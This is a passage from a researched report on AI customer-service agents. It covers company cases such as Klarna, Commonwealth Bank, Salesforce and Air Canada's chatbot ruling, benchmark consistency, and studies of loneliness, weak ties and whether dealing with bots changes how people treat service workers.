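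Employees used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using them in every chat, rather than none, would shorten chats by 4.1% and raise ratings by 0.18 points. But customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days. The assistant made service quicker and more pleasant without solving more problems, so a company would need to track both ratings and repeat contacts to judge its effect.

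With the assistant, the best-rated fifth of the employees received lower ratings and more of their customers came back. Employees at Taobao handle two or three chats at once, and when these top-rated employees used the suggestions, they spent longer away from each customer and replied more slowly. Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool disrupted routines that already worked well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the best workers' service got slightly worse, so a company might do better to give the assistant to new staff first and make it optional for the others.

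The gap between 15% and 1.1% is probably due to differences in the work. Supporting business software takes long conversations and specialist knowledge, so novices can gain a lot from an expert's suggestions. Taobao's employees follow standard procedures for returns and refunds, and they spend some of their chat time waiting for sellers to reply.

Assistance can save far more when the delay comes from the company's own systems. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that the cosmetics company's advisers used to spend 10 minutes clicking through about 15 screens to issue a single discount code, and now type a prompt instead. A 64% cut in handling time would let an adviser deal with almost three times as many cases in the same hours. The figure is L'Oréal's own and has no comparison group, and redesigning the 15 screens might have saved much of that time. Still,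 an AI agent that can operate awkward old software may be cheaper than replacing it, and the shorter wait benefits both the customer and the adviser.

### Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and Salesforce

Klarna, the Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, made the best-known claims for replacing service staff with AI. EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans* reports that the company stopped hiring anyone but engineers in December 2023. Early in 2024 it introduced an assistant built on OpenAI's technology, and the assistant was soon handling two thirds of customer service requests. Klarna equated this with the work of 700 full-time agents and expected it to add $40 million to that year's profit. It also said that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, which is better evidence that the assistant was solving problems than the number of chats it handled.

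In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began recruiting freelance agents, and Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy* quotes his promise that "there will be always a human if you want". Many headlines called this a retreat from AI, which Siemiatkowski denied. In an interview summarised by OODA Loop, he said the assistant still handled about 1.3 million errands a month, work previously done by about 800 people. The new staff would take over more demanding conversations that Klarna had outsourced. Klarna reversed its position on whether customers could count on reaching a person, while the assistant continued to take on more work.

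Klarna has reported larger savings since then. On an earnings call in late 2025, Siemiatkowski said that the assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive (2025). Klarna also reported that between late 2022 and the last quarter of 2025, its revenue doubled while its operating expenses fell 8% and its workforce shrank 49%. The smaller workforce is weak evidence about customer service, because most of Klarna's human agents worked for outside firms and would not have counted as employees.

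Klarna (2026) reports that customer service and operations cost $58 million in the second quarter of 2026, up 14% from $51 million a year earlier. Over the same period, revenue grew by 27%, the value of purchases by 18% and the number of active customers by 8%. Service therefore became cheaper per dollar that customers spent but slightly more expensive per customer. The category covers more than answering enquiries, and nobody knows what Klarna would have spent without the assistant, but these figures fit a moderate saving better than a collapse in costs. Fortune (2026) reports that Siemiatkowski expects the company to shrink from 3,000 employees to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, since about a fifth leave each year. EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group of Early Users* reports that in November 2026 Klarna also began testing an assistant that helps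 with shopping, bookings and returns.

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, reversed a decision to cut jobs. In July 2025 it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, 45 of which it planned to replace with a voice bot on its enquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot had reduced the number of calls reaching staff. According to the union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, calls were increasing, and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

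The following month the bank withdrew the 45 redundancies, apologised to the staff and let them choose between staying and taking a payout. HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* quotes the bank as saying that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The union says the bank would not disclose its call volumes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the bot was creating failure demand or calls were rising for other reasons. Either way, the bank decided how many staff it needed before it knew how much work would remain.

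The bank is still expanding its use of AI. iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* reports that it is extending an AI agent that connects customers to the right support. Neely (2026), in *Commonwealth Bank has mapped every task*, describes how the bank has broken every role down into tasks to see which ones AI could take over and where staff might move. The bank has committed about $90 million over three years to its workforce programme, and more than 34,000 employees use its career platform. Neely, a consultant, thinks most companies lack this task-level planning. It might have prevented the bank's 2025 mistake, but Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports more redundancies among the bank's technology staff.

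Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, made much larger cuts and has kept them. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast in 2025 that it had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, according to Outlook Business' *AI Agents Replaced 4,000 Customer Support Jobs at Salesforce*. VCPost's *Salesforce Workforce Shrinks as Marc Benioff Credits AI for Handling Support Calls* (2025) reported that AI agents were handling nearly half of all customer interactions. Not all 4,000 people lost their jobs, as Salesforce said it had stopped refilling support posts and moved hundreds of people to other departments.

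SightsIn Plus later reported that Salesforce's managers had become less confident in language models, which sometimes strayed from the task or failed to follow complex instructions. The company was moving towards "deterministic" automation, in which software with fixed rules carries out the steps that must happen every time. The report is second-hand and gives two different figures for the job cuts, but the change it describes is sensible, because a program that must always check a customer's identity before a refund does not need a language model for that step.

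Salesforce has since invested more heavily in automated service, agreeing in June 2026 to buy Fin (formerly Intercom), which makes AI agents for customer service, for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026). According to TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch*, Salesforce's own agent product, Agentforce, now brings in about $1.2 billion a year, though many customers doubt that their data is ready for it.

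Smarsh (2026), a Salesforce customer that archives business communications, says that its Agentforce bot has a "deflection rate" of 72% and that another agent saves its support staff more than seven hours per case. Deflection usually means that the customer did not open a case with staff, so it measures the same thing as containment. The time saving is more persuasive because staff stay with the case until it is finished, though again the only source is a press release.

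### Wrong answers and who pays for them

An AI agent can also add costs by promising something the company doesn't offer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could buy a ticket at full price and claim the discount within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the real policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for the discount, and the airline refused.

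In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims online, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. Air Canada had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It also held that the customer, Moffatt, had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

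The ruling does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is simple enough that they may well follow it. It is a weak deterrent, though. If a chatbot misled 50 customers in the same way, the airline refused them all the discount, and only one brought a claim, the airline would keep about C$32,500 and pay C$812. Bad publicity probably costs companies more than damages do.

The technology has improved mostly by making such errors rarer. In 2024 Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Sierra, which sells AI service agents, published τ-bench, which later led to the simulated-bank test. In τ-bench, agents help simulated customers with retail orders and airline bookings, and an agent passes only if the company's records end up correct. To measure consistency, the benchmark runs each task several times and counts the tasks that the agent completes every time. GPT-4o, the best model then available, completed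 about 61% of the retail tasks on one try but fewer than 25% on all eight tries.

If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance of success on every task, it would have completed only about 2% of the tasks eight times in a row. The actual figure was much higher because the model completed some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. This affects cost because a company can learn which requests an agent always fails and send them straight to staff, but it cannot plan for failures that occur at random. Two agents that each score 50% may therefore differ greatly in value. If an agent completes the same half of the tasks every time, a company can safely give it those tasks, whereas an agent with an even chance on each task is not fit to handle any of them.

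Models have improved quickly on the easier tests. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 completed 98.7% of the phone-company tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. If its failures were spread randomly, it would complete about 90% of the tasks eight times in a row. The simulated bank's tasks remain much harder, and the leading model completes only about half of them. An agent that is ready to reset a phone connection may not be ready to settle a disputed card payment. Companies can automate the requests that an agent handles consistently and send the rest to staff.

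### Which limits will shrink

Better models are steadily reducing failures of skill, such as misheard speech, invented policies and forgotten steps in a procedure. But OODA Loop reports that Klarna's pilot bot could not tell people why the company had turned them down for a service. To do that, an agent needs access to the right records as well as a good model. Both obstacles look temporary, but access will take longer to fix because companies have to reorganise their data.

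Raising the bot's true resolution rate from 40% to 70% saves the illustrative company $0.86 per contact and its customers $0.90. Because the company gets only about half of the benefit, it has less reason to improve the bot than its customers would like. It could also save money by making the bot harder to escape. If this meant that only 50% of the customers the bot didn't help came back, rather than 80%, the company would save $0.65 per contact. That is three quarters of what it would save with the better bot, at almost no cost, but customers would be worse off. A more fluent AI agent could make this easier, since people may take longer to realise that a polite and articulate machine is not going to help them.

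Competition can correct these incentives. Suppose one in ten customers with an unresolved problem leaves for a rival, costing the company $50 each in future profit. With a bot that resolves 40% of contained contacts, that loss would average $1.80 per contact, making the bot more expensive than the staff it replaced. A business that depends on repeat customers, as Klarna does, has good reason to worry about quality.

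Contracts can also help by tying payment to solved problems. Intercom charged 99 cents for each conversation that its bot, Fin, resolved, rather than for each one it handled. But it counted a conversation as resolved if the customer left without asking for more help, which includes people who gave up. A stricter contract could require payment only if the customer did not return with the same problem within a week, or if the account showed that the refund had gone through.

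Both remedies work only if the customer can leave or the buyer wants the problem solved. A benefits claimant has no rival office to go to, and if the claimant gives up, the agency may save far more in unpaid benefits than the $6 it would have spent on talking to them.

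## Does losing small everyday contacts make people lonelier?

When a company compares the cost of a bot with the cost of an employee, it also leaves out the value of the conversation to the customer. Critics think these conversations are worth a great deal to some people, and that a town with fewer cashiers and counter clerks will be lonelier. For that to happen, brief exchanges with staff must make people feel better, and the benefit must last or return with each visit. Automation must also take those exchanges away, and people must find nothing to replace them. Psychologists have run good experiments on how brief exchanges make people feel, but they know much less about the other conditions.

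### Loneliness and isolation

*The Nudge Effect of “Happy to Chat” Badges* (Yen, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes social isolation as a lack of contact between a person and their social network, and loneliness as an unpleasant feeling caused by a lack of companionship. A person can therefore be isolated without feeling lonely, or feel lonely after a full day of meetings. A self-service till slightly increases its users' isolation by removing a contact, but it may or may not make them lonelier.

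Loneliness and isolation are both common. Yen and colleagues cite an Ipsos survey in which about a third of adults worldwide reported loneliness. On a measure closer to isolation, the World Happiness Report (2025) found that 19% of young adults worldwide said in 2023 that they had nobody to count on for support, up from about 14% in 2006. AI agents arrived too late to explain this rise, but self-service tills arrived early enough to have contributed.

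Automation is likely to hurt most where a shop is somebody's main source of company. In Age UK's *Supermarkets a social lifeline for millions of older people* (2017), nearly 2.5 million older people say that going to the supermarket gives them a reason to leave the house, and almost 600,000 say they would otherwise have no one to talk to. These are people's own predictions, and Age UK was campaigning on loneliness when it published them. Even if only a third of those 600,000 are right, about 200,000 people would have nobody to talk to if their supermarket had no staff.

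### Do brief exchanges make people feel better?

As a psychology student in Toronto, Gillian Sandstrom used to pass a hot dog stand on her way between two university buildings. She never bought a hot dog, but she and the woman who ran the stand smiled and waved at each other, and Sandstrom felt worse on days when the woman was not there. According to Michigan Public's *Why a stranger's hello can do more than just brighten your day* (2023), the memory later inspired Sandstrom's research on weak ties.

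*Is Efficiency Overrated?* (Sandstrom and Dunn, 2014) describes the best-known experiment from that research. Michigan Public reports that the researchers recruited 60 people outside a Starbucks in Vancouver and gave each a gift card. They told a random half to smile, make eye contact and chat briefly with the barista, and the others to be as efficient as possible. Afterwards a second researcher, who did not know what each customer had been told, gave them a questionnaire. The sociable customers were in a better mood and felt a stronger sense of belonging, which seemed to explain part of the difference in mood.

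An experiment with about 30 people in each group will miss a true effect of half a standard deviation roughly half the time, so a single result needs repeating. This experiment also compared being friendly with being deliberately brisk, so it doesn't show whether an ordinary, half-attentive purchase from a barista is any better than one from a machine.

Nicholas Epley and Juliana Schroeder studied conversations between passengers on trains and buses in Chicago. In Chicago Booth's *Mom was wrong*, Epley says that commuters had a more positive journey when they connected with a stranger than when they sat alone. The British Psychological Society noted that introverts and extraverts both enjoyed talking, but that the results might be specific to American cities. Schroeder, Lyons and Epley therefore studied London commuters, who have a reputation for keeping to themselves, in *Hello, stranger?*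 (2021). They randomly assigned people on station platforms to strike up a conversation, sit alone with their thoughts or do what they normally did. The 383 participants rated their mood before and after the journey on a scale from −3 (much worse than normal) to 3 (much better).

| Instruction | Mood people expected | Mood they reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Talk to a fellow passenger | 0.73 | 0.89 |
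| Sit alone | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Do what you normally do | 0.19 | 0.41 |

Being asked to talk improved the journey by 0.50 standard deviations compared with a normal commute, and by 0.55 compared with sitting alone. A randomly chosen person from the talking group would report a better mood than one from the normal group about 64% of the time. The researchers registered their predictions and analysis plan in advance.

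In the London experiment, about 11% of the talking group left on hearing that they had to start a conversation, compared with 4% of the normal group and 1% of the solitary group. This removed some of the people who most dislike talking to strangers, which makes conversation look more beneficial than it was. But only 78% of those who stayed in the talking group talked to anyone, and the analysis also included those who didn't, which makes conversation look less beneficial.

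Findings from conversations on trains may not apply to shops, because longer conversations went with better moods and an exchange at a till may last only a few seconds. The closest experiment to a service encounter is in *Minimal social interactions with strangers predict greater subjective well-being* (Gunaydin, Oztekin and colleagues, 2020). Among 265 commuters, those who greeted or thanked a shuttle driver, or wished the driver well, felt better than those who did not speak. The team had earlier found the same pattern in a survey of 856 commuters. Even a few polite words seem to help, though the experiment measured only how passengers felt at the time.

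The London team also asked another 148 commuters to predict their mood. Those who imagined having a conversation with a stranger predicted 1.00 on the same scale, while those who imagined *trying* to have one predicted 0.48. The risk of a rebuff seems to be why people so rarely talk to strangers. A customer at a counter doesn't face that risk, because both people already have a reason to speak. Service staff may therefore give many shy people conversations they would never start elsewhere.

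Schroeder and colleagues discuss a less encouraging 2019 study by Quoidbach and colleagues, who asked people about their mood at intervals during the day. People who were around strangers were less happy than they had been when last asked, and Quoidbach's team concluded that interactions with strangers are unpleasant on average. Schroeder and colleagues reply that many of those people may not have been talking at all, since sitting in a doctor's waiting room would count as being around strangers. That is a fair reply, but a trip to the post office involves queuing as well as chatting, and automation may remove both.

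### Evidence from ordinary days

Diary studies track people without telling them to be sociable. Sandstrom and Dunn (2014), in *Social Interactions and Well-Being*, found that students were happier and felt more belonging on days when they interacted with more classmates than usual. Michigan Public describes another group of more than 50 people who carried two clickers for six days, one for counting conversations with people close to them and one for weak ties. They too were happier on days with more weak-tie conversations. Because each person is compared with themselves, the results can't be explained by cheerful people having more acquaintances, though a good day may also make people chattier.

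*When close ties falter, do minimal interactions matter?* (Aşçıgil, Özer and colleagues, 2025) is a 21-day diary study. On days when participants found close friends and relatives more responsive than usual, they also had more brief exchanges with others. When the analysis included both, this responsiveness predicted happiness, but the number of brief exchanges did not.

Aşçıgil and colleagues also found that on days when close friends and relatives were less responsive than usual, people who had at least one brief exchange were happier than people who had none. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs confirming, but it fits the idea that small contacts matter most to people who have little else, such as those who live alone and seldom hear from family.

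Most of the people in these studies were students, commuters and coffee drinkers. Probably few were like the older shoppers in Age UK's figures, who would otherwise have no one to talk to. An average across mostly busy people could easily hide a large effect on isolated ones.

### Does the benefit last?

Feeling better for an hour is different from being less lonely. In the doctoral dissertation *Social interactions and well-being* (2013), Sandstrom asked people to increase their daily contact with weak ties for ten days. They reported more flourishing, and their loneliness fell somewhat more than in a comparison group. But there were no broad changes in happiness or belonging, which had both improved in the coffee shop. Epley, quoted by Chicago Booth, likewise accepts that a chat with a fellow passenger may do less for people in the long run than friendship does.

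The fall in loneliness is the result most relevant to the argument about automation, and it is modest. But the trial added contacts, while automation removes them, and the two effects may not be the same size. Someone who already talks to ten people a day will probably gain little from an eleventh, but losing the only conversation of the day may matter a great deal.

A brief lift in mood from talking to a cashier can still matter if it happens every day. A shopper who switches to self-service would then lose a regular small pleasure, but wouldn't necessarily become lonely.

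Mood scales also don't measure the practical help that acquaintances can give. Anannya Dasgupta, a professor who lives alone in Chennai, told Michigan Public about a driver she had hired for hospital visits. When the hospital admitted her for surgery, he took her car home, left the keys with the security officer and collected her after her discharge. A few days later he phoned to ask how she was. She said, "My life here is held up by weak ties." Such help usually depends on meeting the same person more than once, but the experiments on trains and in coffee shops covered single meetings.

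### What happens when the staff go

Very few studies have measured loneliness before and after a shop, bank or public office replaced its staff. Campaigners mostly rely on reasonable inference and individual cases. The charity Re-engage argues that digital customer service is making older people lonelier by removing the only conversations some of them have. It describes an 83-year-old woman from Newton Aycliffe, in north-east England, who regularly visits a friend in Saltburn. She could make the whole journey by train but can't use the ticket machines at her station, which makes it harder to see her friend as well as depriving her of contact with a ticket clerk.

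Quartz's *A study says supermarkets can help older people fight loneliness* describes University of Hertfordshire research that found food shopping is a social experience for older people and that new technology is eroding it. Wendy Wills, the study's leader, said older shoppers want to stay active but feel intimidated because they know they are slow. The researchers recommended slow lanes. Their work explains why a fast, automated shop might keep older people away, but it does not measure how lonely they become.

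Lockdowns in 2020 removed casual contacts suddenly and almost completely. Experts in Harvard Gazette's *The value of talking to strangers — and nodding acquaintances* (2020) warned that losing baristas and bus drivers could harm people's emotional health. *The importance of high quality real-life social interactions during the COVID-19 pandemic* analyses repeated mood reports from people in Germany under contact restrictions. They felt better with someone in person than alone, but online contact made no detectable difference. The effect of in-person company was small, and lockdowns also kept people from friends and relatives, so the results can't isolate the effect of losing casual contacts such as cashiers.

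*Weak ties and the value of social connections for autistic people* reports that some autistic people interviewed about the pandemic had not expected to miss incidental contact. One describes waving every day to a man who always wore headphones, and being surprised at how much it had helped. Weak ties can also make up most of a person's social life. Another interviewee, who lives alone, says that conversations with students and colleagues at work, followed by an evening of solitude, are "pretty much enough" social contact, and found lockdown difficult without those conversations.

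Companies could test directly whether automation makes people lonelier. When Systembolaget converted randomly chosen shops to self-service in the 1990s, researchers studied what customers bought but not how they felt. A bank or supermarket chain that automates its branches in stages could choose the order at random and survey nearby residents about loneliness before and after. The survey would need to include enough people who live alone, since an average across all customers could hide serious harm to a few.

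### Jumbo's chat checkouts

The Dutch supermarket chain Jumbo opened its first chat checkout, or *Kletskassa*, in Vlijmen in the summer of 2019. According to De Eerstelijns (2023), a Dutch magazine on local health care, Jumbo aimed to have them in 200 shops in 2023 and paid particular attention to areas with a lot of loneliness. The Conversation reports that Jumbo trains the staff to recognise signs of loneliness and to come up with local projects against isolation.

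The checkouts were one of many Dutch efforts to reduce loneliness. Zeit Online's *Plaudern im Supermarkt* (2023) lists others, including a restaurant charity that serves lonely people a three-course dinner for €7.50 once a week in 19 cities, and banks that campaign to keep shops and community centres open in villages.

Jumbo says the first checkout was a success, citing positive reactions from customers and staff enthusiasm. These reactions suggest that people like the idea, but they don't measure loneliness, and no independent evaluation seems to have followed regular users over time. An evaluation would also have to find out who uses the lane. If most users are sociable shoppers who would have chatted anyway, it will do little for isolation. Lonely people might not want to stand in a queue that marks them as lonely.

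The chat checkout does have one advantage over other ways of getting strangers to talk. Yen and colleagues showed 1,738 adults in England pictures of people on a high street, some wearing a badge that said "Happy to Chat". People thought the badge wearers friendlier and more trustworthy, and were more willing to acknowledge them, for instance with a smile or a nod. They were not significantly more willing to start a conversation. A cashier at a chat checkout can start the conversation as part of the job. (The badge study used images and stated intentions, so people might act differently in a real street.)

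In a poll of 10,000 British adults for the Belonging Forum (2025), which campaigns on social isolation, 43% supported chat checkouts. Support fell to 34% when the pollsters mentioned that there might be fewer regular tills.

### Can an AI agent keep people company?

Replacing staff with AI would matter less if talking to AI eased loneliness as well as talking to people does. The psychologist Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues tested this with 296 students in their first semester at university, when many know few people. For two weeks, some students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some chatted with an AI "friend" and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

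404 Media reports that the researchers instructed the bot to listen actively, show empathy and help the student adjust to university. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Chatting with the bot reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day. Low use does not explain the difference, because students wrote about as much to the bot as to a person, between eight and ten messages a day.

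beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, which reprints the paper's abstract, notes that brief conversations with chatbots had shown immediate benefits in earlier research. AI company may therefore have the same weakness as a chat with a barista, which improves the moment more reliably than the month. The human texting did last the full two weeks with the same partner, and that may be why it worked. A fellow first-year student is also somebody you might meet for lunch, which a bot can never be.

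The trial compared a machine with a peer in the same situation rather than with a cashier, and students are unlike widowed pensioners. Still, the bot had advantages that a service agent lacks, because its designers built it to be a supportive friend and students talked to it daily. A bank's AI agent that settles a disputed charge and closes the chat is much less likely to ease anyone's loneliness. Habitual use might also make people less inclined to look for human company. In the 28-day experiment that Shi, Fang and colleagues ran with OpenAI, personal conversations with ChatGPT shifted people's preferences away from humans.

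### Time for friends, and relief from strangers

Defenders of automation can agree that chatting with a cashier is pleasant but argue that people have better uses for the time. If self-service saves a parent ten minutes a day, the parent can spend them with a child, and the diary study by Aşçıgil and colleagues suggests that close relationships matter more for happiness than brief exchanges do. But the argument depends on how people use the time they save, which none of these studies tracked. They may well spend it on their phones or at work, and someone who lives alone and has lost touch with friends has no one closer to spend it with.

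Michigan Public reports that the psychologist Hanne Collins and colleagues, using data from eight countries, found that people were happier when their daily conversations included a richer mix of relationships. A person who talks to strangers and acquaintances as well as family and friends is likely to be happier than one who talks only to friends and colleagues. The finding is a correlation, but it suggests that more time with a friend may not fully replace a brief chat with a shopkeeper.

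Many people would rather not talk to shop staff. The Los Angeles Times (2023) describes an American survey by PlayUSA, a website about online gambling, in which 66% of respondents would choose a self-service kiosk over a staffed checkout, often because it was quicker or because they preferred not to talk. In the same survey, two thirds said that technology had made it harder to connect with others. These answers are compatible, since each shopper may reasonably choose the faster till and still regret how the shop changes, as the belonging argument predicts.

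Contact that people don't choose may do them little good. *Choice Matters More with Others* concludes that having a choice matters more for wellbeing when people are with others than when they are alone. Most of the experiments on brief exchanges asked participants to be friendly to someone else, so the participants controlled how the conversation began. The experiments did not test how a tired customer feels when a cashier insists on chatting, or whether the cashier enjoys it. The coffee-shop study measured customers' moods but not baristas', although having to be warm to several hundred people a day is emotional labour.

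People's preferences also vary with the errand. In the Belonging Forum's poll, 41% preferred staff for their main supermarket shop and 30% preferred self-service, while 40% were happy with automation when buying only a few items and 53% were happy with it for basic banking. People over 55, especially women, and people with disabilities had the strongest preference for being served by a person. Shops that keep staffed tills beside the machines let the people who most value this contact keep it, as long as enough other customers use the tills for the shop to keep them open.

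## Does dealing with machines change how people treat service workers?

Some critics fear that customers who get used to ordering software about will start to see service workers as equipment too, an attitude Haslam called mechanistic dehumanisation. Automation could also make the job worse without making customers any ruder, by leaving staff with the customers the machines couldn't help. Workers would notice more abuse in either case, but kinder chatbot design might help with the first problem, while the second might require better staffing.

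### Experiments on machines that seem to have feelings

People often judge a group by the example on their minds. Thinking about a politician caught in a scandal, for instance, lowers their trust in politicians generally. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, argue that emotional machines affect our view of people in the same way. When a machine seems to have feelings, we see it as more like a person. But we still think it has less of a mind than a person does, so we come to see people as having less of a mind too.

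Nobody in their five main studies talked to a machine. In one, 195 people watched a clip of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing or doing parkour, and those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind. Participants then rated three proposals in what looked like a separate survey: replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in capsule rooms, and making warehouse staff wear wristbands that track their movements.

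In another study, 280 people read an article about AI that ended by describing it as either responsive to human emotions or incapable of understanding them. They then rated a random stranger on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a mature human being). Those who had read about emotionally responsive AI gave an average rating of 78, and the others gave 83. All then read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose whether to receive an Amazon or a Costco gift card if they won a prize draw.

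In the study closest to a service encounter, 331 people read about a company's virtual assistant. One version adapted its tone to customers' emotional needs, and the other wrote a summary so that customers didn't have to repeat themselves to a human operator. People who read about the emotional assistant rated a human operator 84 on the same scale, compared with 88 in the other group. Participants could then donate a 25-cent bonus to a fund for the mental health of customer service staff.

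| What participants decided | After an emotional machine | After an unemotional machine |
|---|---|---|
| Average support for the three workplace proposals (1 to 7) | 3.04 | 2.64 |
| Chose the Amazon gift card | 65% | 52% |
| Donated their bonus to the staff fund | 37% | 50% |

Intelligence alone did not have this effect. Reading about a virtual therapist made people rate others as less human, but reading about a clever medical diagnosis program did not. The effect reversed when the description of the dancing robot mentioned infrared and X-ray vision, which made it seem unlike a person. If Kim and McGill are right, a sympathetic chatbot makes people see others as less human, but a ticket machine doesn't. In LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025), Kim advises companies to emphasise how AI differs from people and to remind customers when they are about to deal with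 a real person. A friendly persona can also annoy angry customers and put off embarrassed ones.

These results don't show that automation makes people treat staff worse, because Kim and McGill compared emotional machines with unemotional ones, not machines with human employees. In the virtual assistant study, the description of the unemotional version mentioned a human operator, which may have reminded readers of the staff they could help. Readers may also have assumed that staff would need less support if the assistant could soothe customers.

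Kim and McGill registered all their studies in advance and found the same pattern with robots, articles and products. But several of the differences were only narrowly statistically significant, so independent replication matters, and nobody seems to have published a direct one. *Blurring the Boundary between Consumers and Consumption Objects* reports four studies in which people who tended to see objects as human also tended to dehumanise other people. This correlation fits the theory but doesn't show which tendency leads to the other.

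### Does the treatment of bots carry over to people?

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a meta-analysis, finds that people are less helpful and show less moral concern when their partner is artificial than when it is human. This affects service workers only if customers go on to treat people the same way.

*People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,261 people each spent two and a half minutes writing a funny photo caption with a partner. The partner was always GPT-4, but the researchers told some participants that it was a person called Alex. Everyone then rated a caption supposedly written by another participant, Taylor. Those who believed they had worked with an AI gave marks 0.21 to 0.24 standard deviations lower, even when they knew Taylor would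 never see the marks. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who believed their partner was an AI would give the lower mark about 56% of the time. Participants who believed their partner was an AI had also been more demanding with it, though not measurably less polite.

Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, studied 4,171 people playing the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each does best by not cooperating when the other does. Participants played ten rounds with a simple program that they believed was either a bot or a person, then ten with a real person.

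Participants who had started with a supposed bot cooperated less with the real person. In the first experiment, the effect was equivalent to a drop from cooperating half the time to about a third of the time. But these participants were also more likely to doubt that their new partner was human. In the second experiment, which mixed the pairs differently, that doubt disappeared and the effect was smaller, a drop from half the time to about 43%.

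The program's behaviour also affected how participants treated the next person. Those whose first partner had returned their cooperation were more cooperative, whether they had believed that partner was a bot or a human, and those whose partner never cooperated became less cooperative. In the second experiment, the benefit of a cooperative partner faded within about five rounds, while the harm from an uncooperative one appeared later and lasted. So a bot that deals fairly with customers may leave them in a better mood than one that blocks them. The worst case for staff may be a bot with Rho-Bank's fourth-request rule.

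Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human is AI?*, looked at rudeness more directly. They told supervisors to praise ChatGPT, blame it, get angry with it or stay neutral while it helped them with a task. Each participant then wrote an email to an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten to test a product. Raters scored the emails for hostility on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.08 after blaming ChatGPT and 1.21 after praising it. Scores after blaming it and after staying neutral did not differ significantly, so the gap may exist because praising ChatGPT made people kinder, not because blaming it made them harsher.

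### Studies that found no carry-over

Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa raised the same worry earlier, because people give them curt orders. Burton and Gaskin (2019), in *Thank You, Siri*, surveyed and observed 274 people to measure how polite they were to voice assistants and in general. According to BYU's *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* (2019), the researchers expected to find that how people treat assistants affects how they treat each other, but found little reason to worry about adults. They thought children might be different.

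Burton and Gaskin suggested that the assistants of the time seemed too unlike people to influence manners, and predicted that more expressive devices would have a stronger effect. Kim and McGill's theory also implies this, so the two results are compatible. But the 2019 result is less reassuring now, because today's voice agents sound much more human.

The longest trial used a more humanlike machine. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people either chatted with Replika, a companion chatbot, or played word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, there was no significant overall difference in their social health or relationships. People who saw Replika as more human reported a greater effect on their relationships, but the measure counted good and bad effects alike. The trial did not measure how participants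 treated service workers, but it suggests that three weeks of daily conversation with a machine does not greatly damage ordinary social life.

The Taobao experiment studied real customer service chats. Customers whose chats began with the AI and passed to a worker because of a technical problem gave ratings as high as those from customers who had dealt only with a worker. This is some evidence that a few minutes with a machine doesn't reliably make people harsher judges, though customers may not have noticed that they were talking to an AI.

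### From the laboratory to the counter

The experiments assigned people to groups at random, so they can show that believing a partner is a machine changes the next judgement or choice. But they measured only scores for captions, choices in a game, and decisions involving a gift card and 25 cents, and none of the participants spoke to a service worker. A cashier can look a customer in the eye or answer back, and other people in the queue may be watching. This probably restrains most people, though a phone call has no eye contact or onlookers.

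The experiments also measured behaviour minutes after the encounter with the machine. This is closer to a call that goes from a bot straight to an employee than to a shopper dealing with staff a week after using a self-checkout. Years of use might strengthen the effect, or people might learn to keep the two kinds of encounter separate. A project at the Oxford Internet Institute, due to end in December 2026, is studying whether language models change how people see others and, as a result, how much they help or harm them.

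Bystanders might also pick up bad manners. *Customer Reactions to Robot Mistreatment Could Redefine Service Culture* (Willing, 2025) describes research led by Taeshik Gong, which found that customers who see someone mistreat a service robot may either come to accept such behaviour or feel empathy. In Times Higher Education's *Revealing Psychological Pathways Shaping Behavior of Customer Witnessing Robot Mistreatment*, Gong suggests that people who come to see such mistreatment as normal may treat human staff worse too, but the study did not test that.

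A company could run a better test by adding a bot to some randomly chosen phone lines and counting abusive calls. It would have to compare similar calls before and after, because the bot also changes which customers reach staff.

### Harder calls without ruder customers

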